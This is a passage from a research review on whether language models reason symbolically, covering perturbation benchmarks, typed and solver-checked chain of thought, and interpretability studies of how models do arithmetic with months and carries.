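Thatikonda and colleagues conclude that current models do not reliably base their reasoning on a problem's symbolic structure. However, they do not report how often a model flips when it answers the same unedited problem twice, which makes the flip rates hard to interpret. Some of the flipping was probably random, since Llama3-8B's flip rate on the ordering puzzles fell from 23.4 to 8.1 per cent when each model generated several solutions per problem (32 for most models).

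If reversing a comparison in an ordering puzzle leaves the answer unchanged, that comparison was never needed, as long as the answer has to hold in every arrangement the premises allow. For example, the third premise compares limes with plums, and limes must cost either less or more than plums. If figs are the cheapest in both cases, the puzzle can be solved without that premise. These edits are therefore rather like changing an irrelevant clause in a word problem. A model that works out the full ranking before answering has to use the edited premise, but it could find the answer without it.

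### Saying the same thing in other words

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the meaning fixed as well as the answer. Their program puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a line and describes their order in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob". A second version says "Bob is behind Amy" instead. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. They count a model as competent only if it answers both versions correctly at every length, because the rule is the same throughout.

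Let R be the share of pairs where the model gets both versions right, D the share where it gets both wrong, and U the share where it gets exactly one right. Then

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \tfrac{U}{2}$$

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 73.1 per cent, but it got both versions right only 56.8 per cent of the time. That is close to the roughly 53 per cent expected if its answers to the two versions were independent, each with a 73.1 per cent chance of being right.

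Wording still had a separate effect on accuracy. Reshuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but rephrasing them all lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

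Reasoning before answering removed most of these failures. GPT-5.4 scored 77.1 per cent on the original version with no reasoning and 99.9 per cent with high reasoning effort. At high effort, it also scored 99.4 per cent on the rephrased version. On problems with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0 per cent on the original version and 65.0 per cent on the rephrased one, though those prompts differed from the others in more than length.

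A high score here doesn't show that a model followed the chain. If Amy is at one end of the line and in front of Bob, she must be at the front, so a single sentence is enough to answer the question. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model that always answered "figs" would pass every test in which the correct answer stays "figs". Edits that change the correct answer can catch this. If an edit makes figs cost more than limes instead of less, limes become the cheapest, and a model that uses the comparison should switch to limes.

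Thatikonda and colleagues also made edits that changed the answer. On FOLIO, these lowered Gemma3-27B's accuracy from 80.0 to 56.7 per cent and Qwen3-4B's from 94.0 to 71.3, whereas single edits that preserved the answer did not lower Gemma's accuracy and barely affected Qwen's. Gemma gave the original answer to 27.5 per cent of the edited problems and Qwen to 15.9 per cent. Thatikonda and colleagues think Gemma may rely on learned answers, but suggest that the edited problems may simply have been harder for Qwen. However, FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain). If a model's errors were split evenly between the two wrong ones, Gemma would give the original answer about 22 per cent of the time and Qwen about 14 per cent, which is only slightly below the observed rates. On the ordering puzzles, Qwen's accuracy was 95.5 per cent before the answer-changing edits and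 95.2 after them, so it did respond to the comparison in those puzzles.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *DiagnosticIQ*. They built multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers wrote to detect faults in equipment such as chillers and air-handling units. Each question lists sensor readings and asks, for example, for the most likely cause. For the inversion test, they reversed every comparison, so that "more than 5 kW" became "less than 5 kW", and added the option "None of the above", which they counted as the only correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer in 63 per cent of cases, chose "None of the above" in 21 per cent and picked something else in 16 per cent. All eight models tested chose "None of the above" at most 24 per cent of the time.

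De Silva and colleagues conclude that models recognise the rules as templates instead of evaluating them as conditions, but the sample prompt lists only the readings, without the rule that connects them to a fault. In one of the original questions, a chiller is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours, and the right answer is "Could be oil heater". If the comparison is reversed, the chiller is drawing less than 5 kW. An oil heater is still a sensible guess, and better than the other options, which include clogged filters. The engineers' rule no longer detects a fault, but a model can't tell that without knowing the rule. The sample prompt also asks for the "MOST likely cause among the options", which discourages the answer "None of the above".

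The result does show some insensitivity to the readings. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the old answer on about 78 per cent of the ordinary questions, so reversing every comparison and adding an option lowered that rate by only about 15 points. A fairer test of deduction would state the rule in the prompt and add "None of the above" to the ordinary questions, to measure how often models choose it when it is wrong.

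### Misreading or bad reasoning

As with the word problems, a model that gives inconsistent answers may still carry out symbolic steps, because it may have misread the wording and then reasoned correctly. Jiang and Zhai also distinguish interpreting a problem from reasoning with that interpretation, and they accept that pairs of answers cannot show which of the two failed.

A model's written reasoning gives some clues about whether it misread the premises or reasoned badly from them. Thatikonda and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade Qwen3-4B's solutions to 24 AR-LSAT problems. It judged that Qwen3-4B kept to the premises in 20 cases before editing and 18 after three edits, and that its inferences were valid in 18 cases before and 14 after. If the grades are right, both reading and reasoning got worse. But the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart, even in written reasoning. One problem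 says that either Louis or Tiffany, but not both, goes with 1923. A model wrote that if Louis goes with 1922, Tiffany cannot go with 1923, when she must. The grader called this a misread premise, but it could just as well be a bad inference from a premise that the model read correctly.

Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, tested the skills separately, on nine models from 2025 or earlier.

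- Symbolisation means translating a sentence into a formula. With F for "is a rath" and G for "is uffish", "All raths are uffish" becomes ∀x(Fx → Gx), or "for every x, if x is F, then x is G".
- Countermodel construction means describing a tiny world that shows an argument to be invalid. Take the argument "All F are G; a is G; therefore a is F". In a world with two objects, 0 and 1, let 0 be the only F, let both be G, and let a be 1. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false.
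- Validity assessment means picking out which of six candidate conclusions must follow from the premises.

GPT-4o scored 87 per cent on validity but only 10 per cent on countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 per cent on validity and 13 per cent on countermodels. Qwen3-32B was the exception, with 97 per cent on validity, 85 per cent on symbolisation and 89 per cent on countermodels. Its written reasoning was on average 7.5 times as long as that of the other models.

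Rabern and colleagues think the gap suggests reliance on surface patterns. An argument is valid exactly when it has no countermodel, so someone who understands validity should be able to do both tasks. Formatting errors explain only some of the failures, since 73 per cent of the wrong countermodels were well formed, and most of these failed because they made a premise false. But a system can use rules, such as the two syllogism rules, to establish validity without building a countermodel. Choosing from a list is also easier than constructing an answer, and Qwen3-32B's results suggest that a model can close most of the gap by working for longer.

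The symbolisation scores are stronger evidence against the idea that models translate the premises into formulas and then reason correctly from them. Qwen3-32B translated 85 per cent of sentences correctly, and the arguments have three to five premises. If its errors were independent, it would translate all the premises correctly at most 61 per cent of the time, yet it scored 97 per cent on validity. Part of this gap may arise because some conclusions don't depend on every premise, or because a model might represent a sentence's meaning correctly but be unable to write it in this notation. Still, models probably don't judge validity using formulas like the ones they write. A training experiment also supports this conclusion, since fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on symbolisation and countermodels raised its scores on them by 84 and 26 points, but its validity score fell by 6.

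Half of the symbolisation and validity problems used nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, and these made little difference. Average validity scores were 82.8 per cent with nonsense words and 81.1 per cent in English, so the models' success on these problems didn't come from knowledge of the subject. By contrast, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that models struggle more with abstract or unfamiliar topics.

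### Circuits for small deductions

Geonhee Kim and colleagues studied the internal workings of GPT-2 Medium in 2024, using prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should end in C. They found a circuit in which some attention heads suppress the middle term, B, and others carry C to the last position. The circuit works for arbitrary letters, but with real words, heads that carry common knowledge interfere. A and B each appear twice in the prompt, and C appears only once. A model could therefore get the right answer by suppressing repeated terms, much as the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary picks Mary, without representing what "all" means.

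Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues studied a slightly richer task in the same year. Each prompt gives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the truth values of A, B and D, and a question about C or E. Using activation patching in Mistral-7B, they found separate groups of heads that locate the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and select an answer. Two larger Gemma 2 models had similar circuits. These separate roles look more like a series of steps. However, the analysis concerns only the first word of the answer, which names the fact that the proof should start from. It therefore shows how the model selects a premise, but not that the model derives a new proposition, such as "all preac are usni", and passes it to a second rule.

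With a linear probe, Jiang and Zhai could also read the right answer to short ordering problems from the internal vectors of Qwen3.5-9B, even though the model's outputs were biased. The model may therefore sometimes work out the right answer and still give a wrong one. They also switched off selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B. Agreement between the two versions of a problem rose from 81 to 93 per cent because the model got more problems wrong in both versions. Its accuracy fell from 64.5 to 59.0 per cent on the original version and from 59.5 to 52.0 per cent on the rephrased one.

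## Reasoning steps written out and checked for type

A language model's grades of another model's written reasoning can be hard to trust, as the problem about Louis and Tiffany showed. If a model writes its steps in a fixed format, an ordinary program can check them instead. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 solve GSM8K word problems in such a format and checked whether each step had the right kinds of input and output.

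### Proofs as programs

The method uses the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming that underlies proof assistants such as Lean. In programming, a type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Under the correspondence, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof that P implies Q is a program that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A computer can therefore verify a proof by checking that every step of the program takes and returns values of the right types.

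Perrier's system has types for numbers, a few units such as dollars and counts, and a small set of rules. Three of them are:

$$\text{Extract-Number}: \text{String} \to \mathbb{Q}$$

$$\text{Compute-Add}: \mathbb{Q} \times \mathbb{Q} \to \mathbb{Q}$$

$$\text{Therefore}: \mathbb{Q} \to \text{Answer}$$

The first takes a number from the text, the second combines two numbers into one, and the third turns a number into the final answer (ℚ stands for the fractions, including whole numbers). Only values with the same unit can be added, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is forbidden.

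Suppose Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and we want the total. The model writes a short program with two premises, 500 and 60, and two operations:

1. 500 − 60 = 440
2. 500 + 440 = 940

The checker turns this into a graph that links each value to the operation that uses it and each operation to its result. It then looks for a path from the premises to the answer. If the program labels both premises as dollars, both steps pass. In Perrier's example, the program labels the 60 as a count, so the first step fails because it subtracts a count from dollars, even though 940 is the right answer.

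The 60 is an amount of money, so the subtraction was correct and only the label was wrong. Perrier instead treats this as an invalid operation that happened to give the right number. The rules also forbid dividing by dollars, which is a sensible way to work out how many $3 pencils $12 will buy. They also allow some calculations that make no sense. In another of Perrier's problems, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 loose ones, so the total is 6 × 20 + 67 = 187. All three numbers are counts, so a program that added 6, 20 and 67 and answered 93 would also be well typed.

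However, these types specify very little. In Lean, the type of a proof is the theorem it proves, whereas the type of the raspberry program specifies only that it takes three numbers and returns one.

### The test on 199 questions

Perrier ran each of 199 GSM8K questions three times and put each program through two gates. The looser gate requires a path to the answer and valid inputs for at least 30 per cent of the steps. The stricter gate raises that share to 80 per cent, and also requires consistent numbers and correct units in at least 80 per cent of the operations. Joseph's mislabelled program passes the looser gate and fails the stricter one. The final answer is the most common one among the accepted runs, and a question with no accepted runs gets no answer.

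Accuracy was 69.8 per cent with the looser gate and 54.3 per cent with the stricter one, compared with 19.6 per cent when GPT-5 gave only an answer. Under the looser gate, 87.2 per cent of accepted runs and 40.9 per cent of rejected runs were correct.

The first comparison is hard to interpret because the typed runs differ from the baseline in two respects. GPT-5 wrote out its steps, and a program checked them. Results for ordinary chain of thought would separate the two effects, but Perrier reports none. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 95 per cent of the original questions in the GSM-Symbolic study with ordinary written reasoning, so the typed format may even have lowered GPT-5's accuracy.

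The run counts also suggest that most of the improvement came from writing out the steps. Before filtering, 762 of the 1,200 accepted and rejected runs gave the right answer, or 63.5 per cent. This conflicts with Perrier's report that accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent when every run was counted in the vote, which would mean that most of the improvement came from the gate. The two figures can't describe the same runs, because if the majority of three runs is right on only 35.7 per cent of questions, at most 57 per cent of the runs can be right. Three runs on each of 199 questions also make 597 runs, not 1,200, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

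The gap between accepted and rejected runs is better evidence that the check is useful, though some of the gap may come from broken outputs. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut off, and a program that stops early has no path to an answer.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, made the missing comparison with ordinary written solutions, using a similar format. They trained four small models to write a graph of operations, which a program runs to get the answer. On a version of GSM8K with redefined operators, these models averaged 35 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for models trained on written solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they averaged 19 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the models trained on written solutions. Whether a fixed format helps or hurts evidently depends on the problems.

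### Checking steps with a logic solver

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks reasoning written in ordinary prose. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, the model proposes a premise from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver repeats the test.

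In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year until the language model adds a premise about ages:

$$\forall x, y.\ \text{age}(x, y) \leq y - \text{birthYear}(x)$$

Feng and colleagues write that the premise would contradict the step if it had been "Charlie is at most 15", but the two are compatible, because a 14-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15. The solver would report only that the step doesn't follow. It would find a contradiction only if a premise also set a minimum age. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can prove that the formulas follow from the premises, but not that the premises or the translations are right.

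They tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning about three kinds of question. The table gives percentages, and the last column is calculated from their other results.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

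Passing the check is a strong sign of a right answer on the rule puzzles, which are easy to put into logic, but a very weak one on the biomedical questions. A later system, *VeryTrace* (2026), turns calculations into executable expressions and other inferences into standard patterns of deduction.

### Whether the model uses what it writes

Written steps do have advantages as evidence. The intermediate values are separate and visible, and they stay in the text for later steps to use, much like the expressions in Newell and Simon's symbol system. Type labels also fix the kinds of input and output for each step. Researchers can easily test whether a written value affects the answer by changing 440 to 450 and checking whether the model answers 950.

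But a model can write a well-typed solution without having followed those steps to reach its answer. It might work out 187 first and then write steps that lead there, or it might recall a published solution to the raspberry problem. Type checking can't distinguish these cases because the text is the same. Perrier compared the typed programs with GPT-5's ordinary written reasoning and found that at least half of the operations matched in 81 per cent of accepted runs. However, this only compares two texts, and Perrier accepts that neither is necessarily what drives the model.

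Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, at three successive stages of its training, uses the carries it writes down when adding. In a typical solution, the model writes that the tens column gives 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1, and then it adds the 1 in the hundreds column. Dalton blocked the model's attention to chosen sentences while it wrote the rest of the solution.

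Hiding only the sentence that added the carry did little more damage than hiding a random sentence, perhaps because the model could still read the carry in the sentence before. When Dalton hid both sentences, the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, while hiding a random pair lowered it to 78.6 per cent. The percentages fit counts out of 28, so the gap between these two results is probably about seven problems. Hiding the carry sentences also changed digits in other columns and made the model less likely to finish, so a more precise test would be to change the written carry from 1 to 0 and check whether the next digit falls by one.

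Other results show that the text as a whole affects the answer. Dalton took ten wrong solutions to sums, all written by the earliest version of the model. Both that version and the fully trained one could do these sums without written reasoning. When given the wrong solution up to its final answer, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the fully trained version seven times. Both versions may have copied a total from near the end without following the carries.

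The models often didn't need the written method at all. On 100 sums with two or four digits, the earliest version got 99 right and the fully trained one 98 with no written reasoning. When Dalton gave them two-thirds of a written solution and then asked for the answer, they got only 17 to 22 right. A correct column-by-column solution is therefore no proof that the model had to work column by column, even though a half-finished one clearly affects what it answers. (Dalton could partly read the carries from the model's internal vectors too, but the attempts to change them there did not reliably change the answer as predicted.)

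Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined the internal computation behind each written step. They replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with more interpretable substitutes, traced which internal features influenced each step, and trained a classifier to spot wrong steps from the shape of the graph of these influences. Given one right and one wrong arithmetic step, the classifier would rate the wrong one as more suspect about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best alternative method. On GSM8K, the figures were 70 and 63 per cent.

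So correct and incorrect steps tend to come from different computations. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, which suggests that those features causally affect whether a step is correct. But the classifier doesn't identify which operation the model used. A model could write "15 + 7 = 22" by adding or by remembering the sum, and either way its graph might look like those of other correct steps.

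### Type labels on hidden steps

Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TYLER*, put labelled steps inside the model. While writing, the model can call one of three hidden operators, intended for planning, updating the state of the problem and applying a standard procedure. Each operator adds to the context a few vectors that don't correspond to words but that the model can use in later steps.

In the first stage of training, operators are placed by simple rules based on the layout of written solutions. The planning operator goes at the start of a solution, the updating operator after blank lines and step numbers, and the procedure operator before formulas and blocks of code. Training then adjusts all three to help predict the solution's text, but nothing in this stage requires the updating operator to update anything. In the second stage, the model learns by reinforcement when to call each operator.

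With these operators, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 65.8 per cent. About three-quarters of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. With ordinary written reasoning, the model had scored 16.2 per cent on that set, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues marked any answer outside a box as wrong, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

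Some evidence suggests that the operators learned different things. Swapping the planning and updating operators lowered the average to 60.4 per cent, and removing the updating operator led to more errors in arithmetic and in tracking the state of a problem. But on GSM8K, the swap lowered accuracy only from 92.87 to 92.49 per cent, or about five questions out of 1,319. The effect may have been small because the model seldom called the operators on those questions. Lin and colleagues also found that the three operators' vectors form separate clusters, but this would be likely whatever the operators had learned, since each has its own final layer.

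These results show that the operators aren't interchangeable, but they don't show that each operator performs the function it is named for. Lin and colleagues describe the roles as "learned rather than guaranteed by construction". The labels also aren't types in Perrier's sense. All three operators take the whole context and return a list of vectors, so none can receive an input of the wrong kind.

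A test of the updating operator would have to change a value. A second problem could have someone spend $400 in May and $30 more in June, with half of June's spending as the answer. An experimenter could then copy the operator's vectors from that problem into Joseph's, before the model has written June's spending in either. If the vectors hold June's spending and the model uses it, Joseph's total should change from 940 to 930.

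## Adding numbers and months inside the network

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, can work out which month comes six months after August without writing out any steps. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It does this in one forward pass, a single run through its layers.

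A probe can find a circle in Llama's vectors for the twelve months, arranged in calendar order, but the model doesn't seem to add by moving round it. If it did, it wouldn't matter whether the count crossed the end of the year. But Llama answered every question correctly when the sum of the month's number and the offset (the number of months to add) was 12 or less, and only 55 per cent when it was more.

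### Copying a total from one question to another

Feucht and colleagues used activation patching, but copied only a few directions of the residual stream instead of whole vectors. They used training to find directions that changed the answer in the predicted way. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. Just before the MLP of layer 18 (of 32), the month and the offset had separate directions, and swapping the month worked 93 per cent of the time. Right after the MLP, swapping the month mostly failed and swapping the answer began to work, so this MLP seems to combine the month and the offset.

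A search like this can find directions that control the answer without showing what they represent. Copying a result from one task into another is a better test, because the search was run on each task separately. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer February. With such patches, the model gave the expected month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly.

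When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, the patch produced the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. It never made the name of a month more likely. Totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both mean March.

The patch carried a number, which the later layers turned into a month in one setting and output as a number in the other. If it had carried the finished answer, it would have pushed the sum towards "February".

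The same method worked for hours on a 24-hour clock. For weekdays, the copied totals matched only if Monday counted as 5, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues chose these numberings to fit the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, so weekdays are weaker evidence.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Llama represents the total as a position on several circles at once. Each circle records the remainder after division by a different number, called its period. On the circle with period T, the number n is the point

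$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

so numbers that differ by T share a point. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features. The table shows the remainders for 6 + 8 on four of the circles.

| Period | 6 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The network does a separate small sum on each circle. On the circle of 10, moving eight places forward from 6 passes zero and ends at 4. The first three totals would fit 4, 14, 24 or 34. The circle of 20 narrows these to 14 and 34, and the circles of 50 and 100 can distinguish between those two.

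The circle of 100 could in principle be enough on its own for numbers below 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle of 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company behind the study, suggests that the small circles are there to add precision. In one test, Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that deal with odd and even totals, and the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

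Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, which takes multiplication:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do most of the adding. In about 17 of them, one value depends on the month, day or hour and the other on the offset. For instance, one neuron has a value that is high when the hour is a multiple of five and another that is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The neurons for each period write to the circle with that period, and their outputs sum to a vector pointing at the total.

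These 28 neurons make up about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues located them with probes trained only on plain sums, then changed the positions on them during month questions. Changing the total from 7 to 6 in "What is four months after March?" should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally produced the intended month. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Other parts of the model's state probably also carry information about the total, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

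### Past the end of the year

Llama's accuracy on month questions fell as totals rose further above 12, to 68 per cent for totals from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for totals from 25 to 36. For example, "twenty months after October" has a total of 30, which corresponds to June. When the model got questions like this wrong, patching into a plain sum still produced the right total 63 per cent of the time. So the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does that conversion.

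This is one of the clearest candidates for a typed symbolic step in a language model. The model converts a month to a number, adds a second number using a step that also serves hours and plain sums, and converts the result back to a month. It presumably turns August into 8 from memory, which doesn't weaken the case because no formula gives a month's number from its name. The case is weakest for the conversion back to a month, which doesn't work the same way for every number. Feucht and colleagues tested only this model, and only on questions that count forwards.

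Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the same model. At first, it correctly answered 36.3 per cent of month questions with totals of up to 96. Ordinary training on the answers to questions with totals of up to 24 raised this to 71.9 per cent. They trained another copy without any answers, only pushing its circles for the month and the offset closer to perfect circles. This worked just as well, raising the score to 73.3 per cent.

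Training must also have changed something outside the circles. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent, but copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most recovered most of the gain. The limited effect of the circles fits the earlier finding that the model often adds correctly but fails at the conversion, since tidier circles for the month and the offset would do little for a model that already had the right total.

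### A bag of heuristics

Earlier work on plain arithmetic gave less tidy results. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3, all dating from 2021 to 2024. They used problems whose numbers each fit in one token, which for Llama 3 8B means whole numbers up to 1,000.

One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Other neurons respond to simpler facts, such as the first number being even. If some neurons also made results ending in 8 more likely, they and the range neuron would together leave 158, 168 and 178 as the likeliest answers, and further neurons would have to raise 158 above the other two. No single neuron does the subtraction. Each makes some answers slightly more likely,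 and the model gives the answer with the largest combined increase. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to explain most of the model's behaviour on each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a type of heuristic. That figure depends on their own list of types, and they counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60 per cent. They found stronger evidence by switching off all the neurons of one type, which lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where that heuristic should apply. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

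The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer less support. A lack of heuristics therefore doesn't seem to explain the errors. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. Like Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers used interpretable substitutes, whose units they call features. They found that the model follows several paths in parallel, including one that estimates the answer and one that works out its last digit.

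On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92. On the other path, a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 leads to one for totals ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers call the 6-and-9 feature a look-up feature because it acts like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

There is a mathematical reason for having a look-up step. Suppose a simple unit becomes active whenever f(a) + g(b) is positive, where f(a) is the contribution of the first number and g(b) that of the second. Then

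$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The unit is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. Detecting "the total is 5" in general takes more than one step, and look-up features provide the step in between.

The researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place, and the tens digit stayed correct. When they suppressed the feature for a final 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. So the paths are partly separate, but this account doesn't predict every digit.

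The look-up feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model must predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and the 6-and-9 feature is active again. Swapping it for the 9-and-9 feature changed the prediction to 1998. The model uses the same mechanism for sums that look quite different, as Llama does for months and hours.

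The two accounts look more alike if we work through 36 + 59 on Llama's circles. The circle of 10 takes 6 and 9 to 5, as the last-digit path does. The circle of 100 puts the total near 95 but can't place it exactly, which is roughly what the other path does. Neither account resembles the method taught in school, though Claude describes that method when asked how it got 95. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

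### Carries

People add long numbers from right to left, carrying as they go. A language model writes the leftmost digit of the answer first, so unless it has already written out its working, it has to compute any carry from the columns to the right before it writes their digits.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, which they gave 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each. They describe the carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential. For the digit at position p, counting from the left, it is

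$$\Phi_p = \frac{r_{p+1}}{10} + \frac{r_{p+2}}{100} + \cdots$$

where each r is the sum of the digits in one column to the right, ignoring carries. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns sum to 5, 14 and 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds it down. An error of 0.1 would not change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.02 it could turn a carry of 1 into 0, making the digit one too low. The model's mistakes fit this pattern. On a two-dimensional map of its final-layer vectors, cases with the same column sum form a line that runs through the clusters for neighbouring digits as the carry potential rises. Most mistakes lie between clusters.

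However, the final-layer vector directly determines the output digit, so a model that gave 5 and 6 similar probabilities might have a vector between those clusters, whether or not it had computed a carry potential. Wen and colleagues could correct some wrong digits using the column sums and potentials that their probes recovered. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model gets its answer by rounding a potential.

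Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found a more explicit carry in a tiny transformer they trained from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. With a space between digits, the best of three training runs got 89 per cent of the products exactly right, compared with 1 per cent for a single run without spaces. This is possibly because the model predicts each digit from the position just before it, and a space leaves that position free for the carry.

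They found that the vectors at the space before a digit form a ring, ordered by the carry into that digit's column. To test whether the model uses this ring, they copied vectors between problems that had the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries. For example, in 47 × 86 the units give 7 × 6 = 42, so the carry into the tens is 4. The tens column is 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, and adding the carry makes 84, so the tens digit is 4. In 92 × 48 the tens column is also 80, but the carry is 1, so the digit is 1. Copying the vector before the tens digit from 92 × 48 into 47 × 86 should therefore change the digit from 4 to 1. For one of the middle columns, copying vectors this way gave the predicted digit in up to 84 per cent of cases before the last layer.

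But 1 is also the final tens digit of 92 × 48. The patch would have the same effect if the vector held the carry, the column's total of 81 or the digit itself. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs cannot distinguish the carry from the total, and say that pairs with different column sums could. The ring's points follow the order of the carries in a middle layer and group by digit only at the end, which suggests that the vector holds the carry.

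### What mistakes in long sums reveal

Larger models also make mistakes with carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4 per cent of the errors by the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 per cent for GPT-5. Developers have since replaced these 2025 models, so the error rates may be out of date.

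One kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The right answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. With the first number shifted one place to the left, the sum is 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer beginning 567900 counts as misaligned. Six digits would almost never match by chance, so a model that makes this mistake has added correctly for at least six digits but paired the digits wrongly. Tokens seem to play a part, since GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes and the model was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

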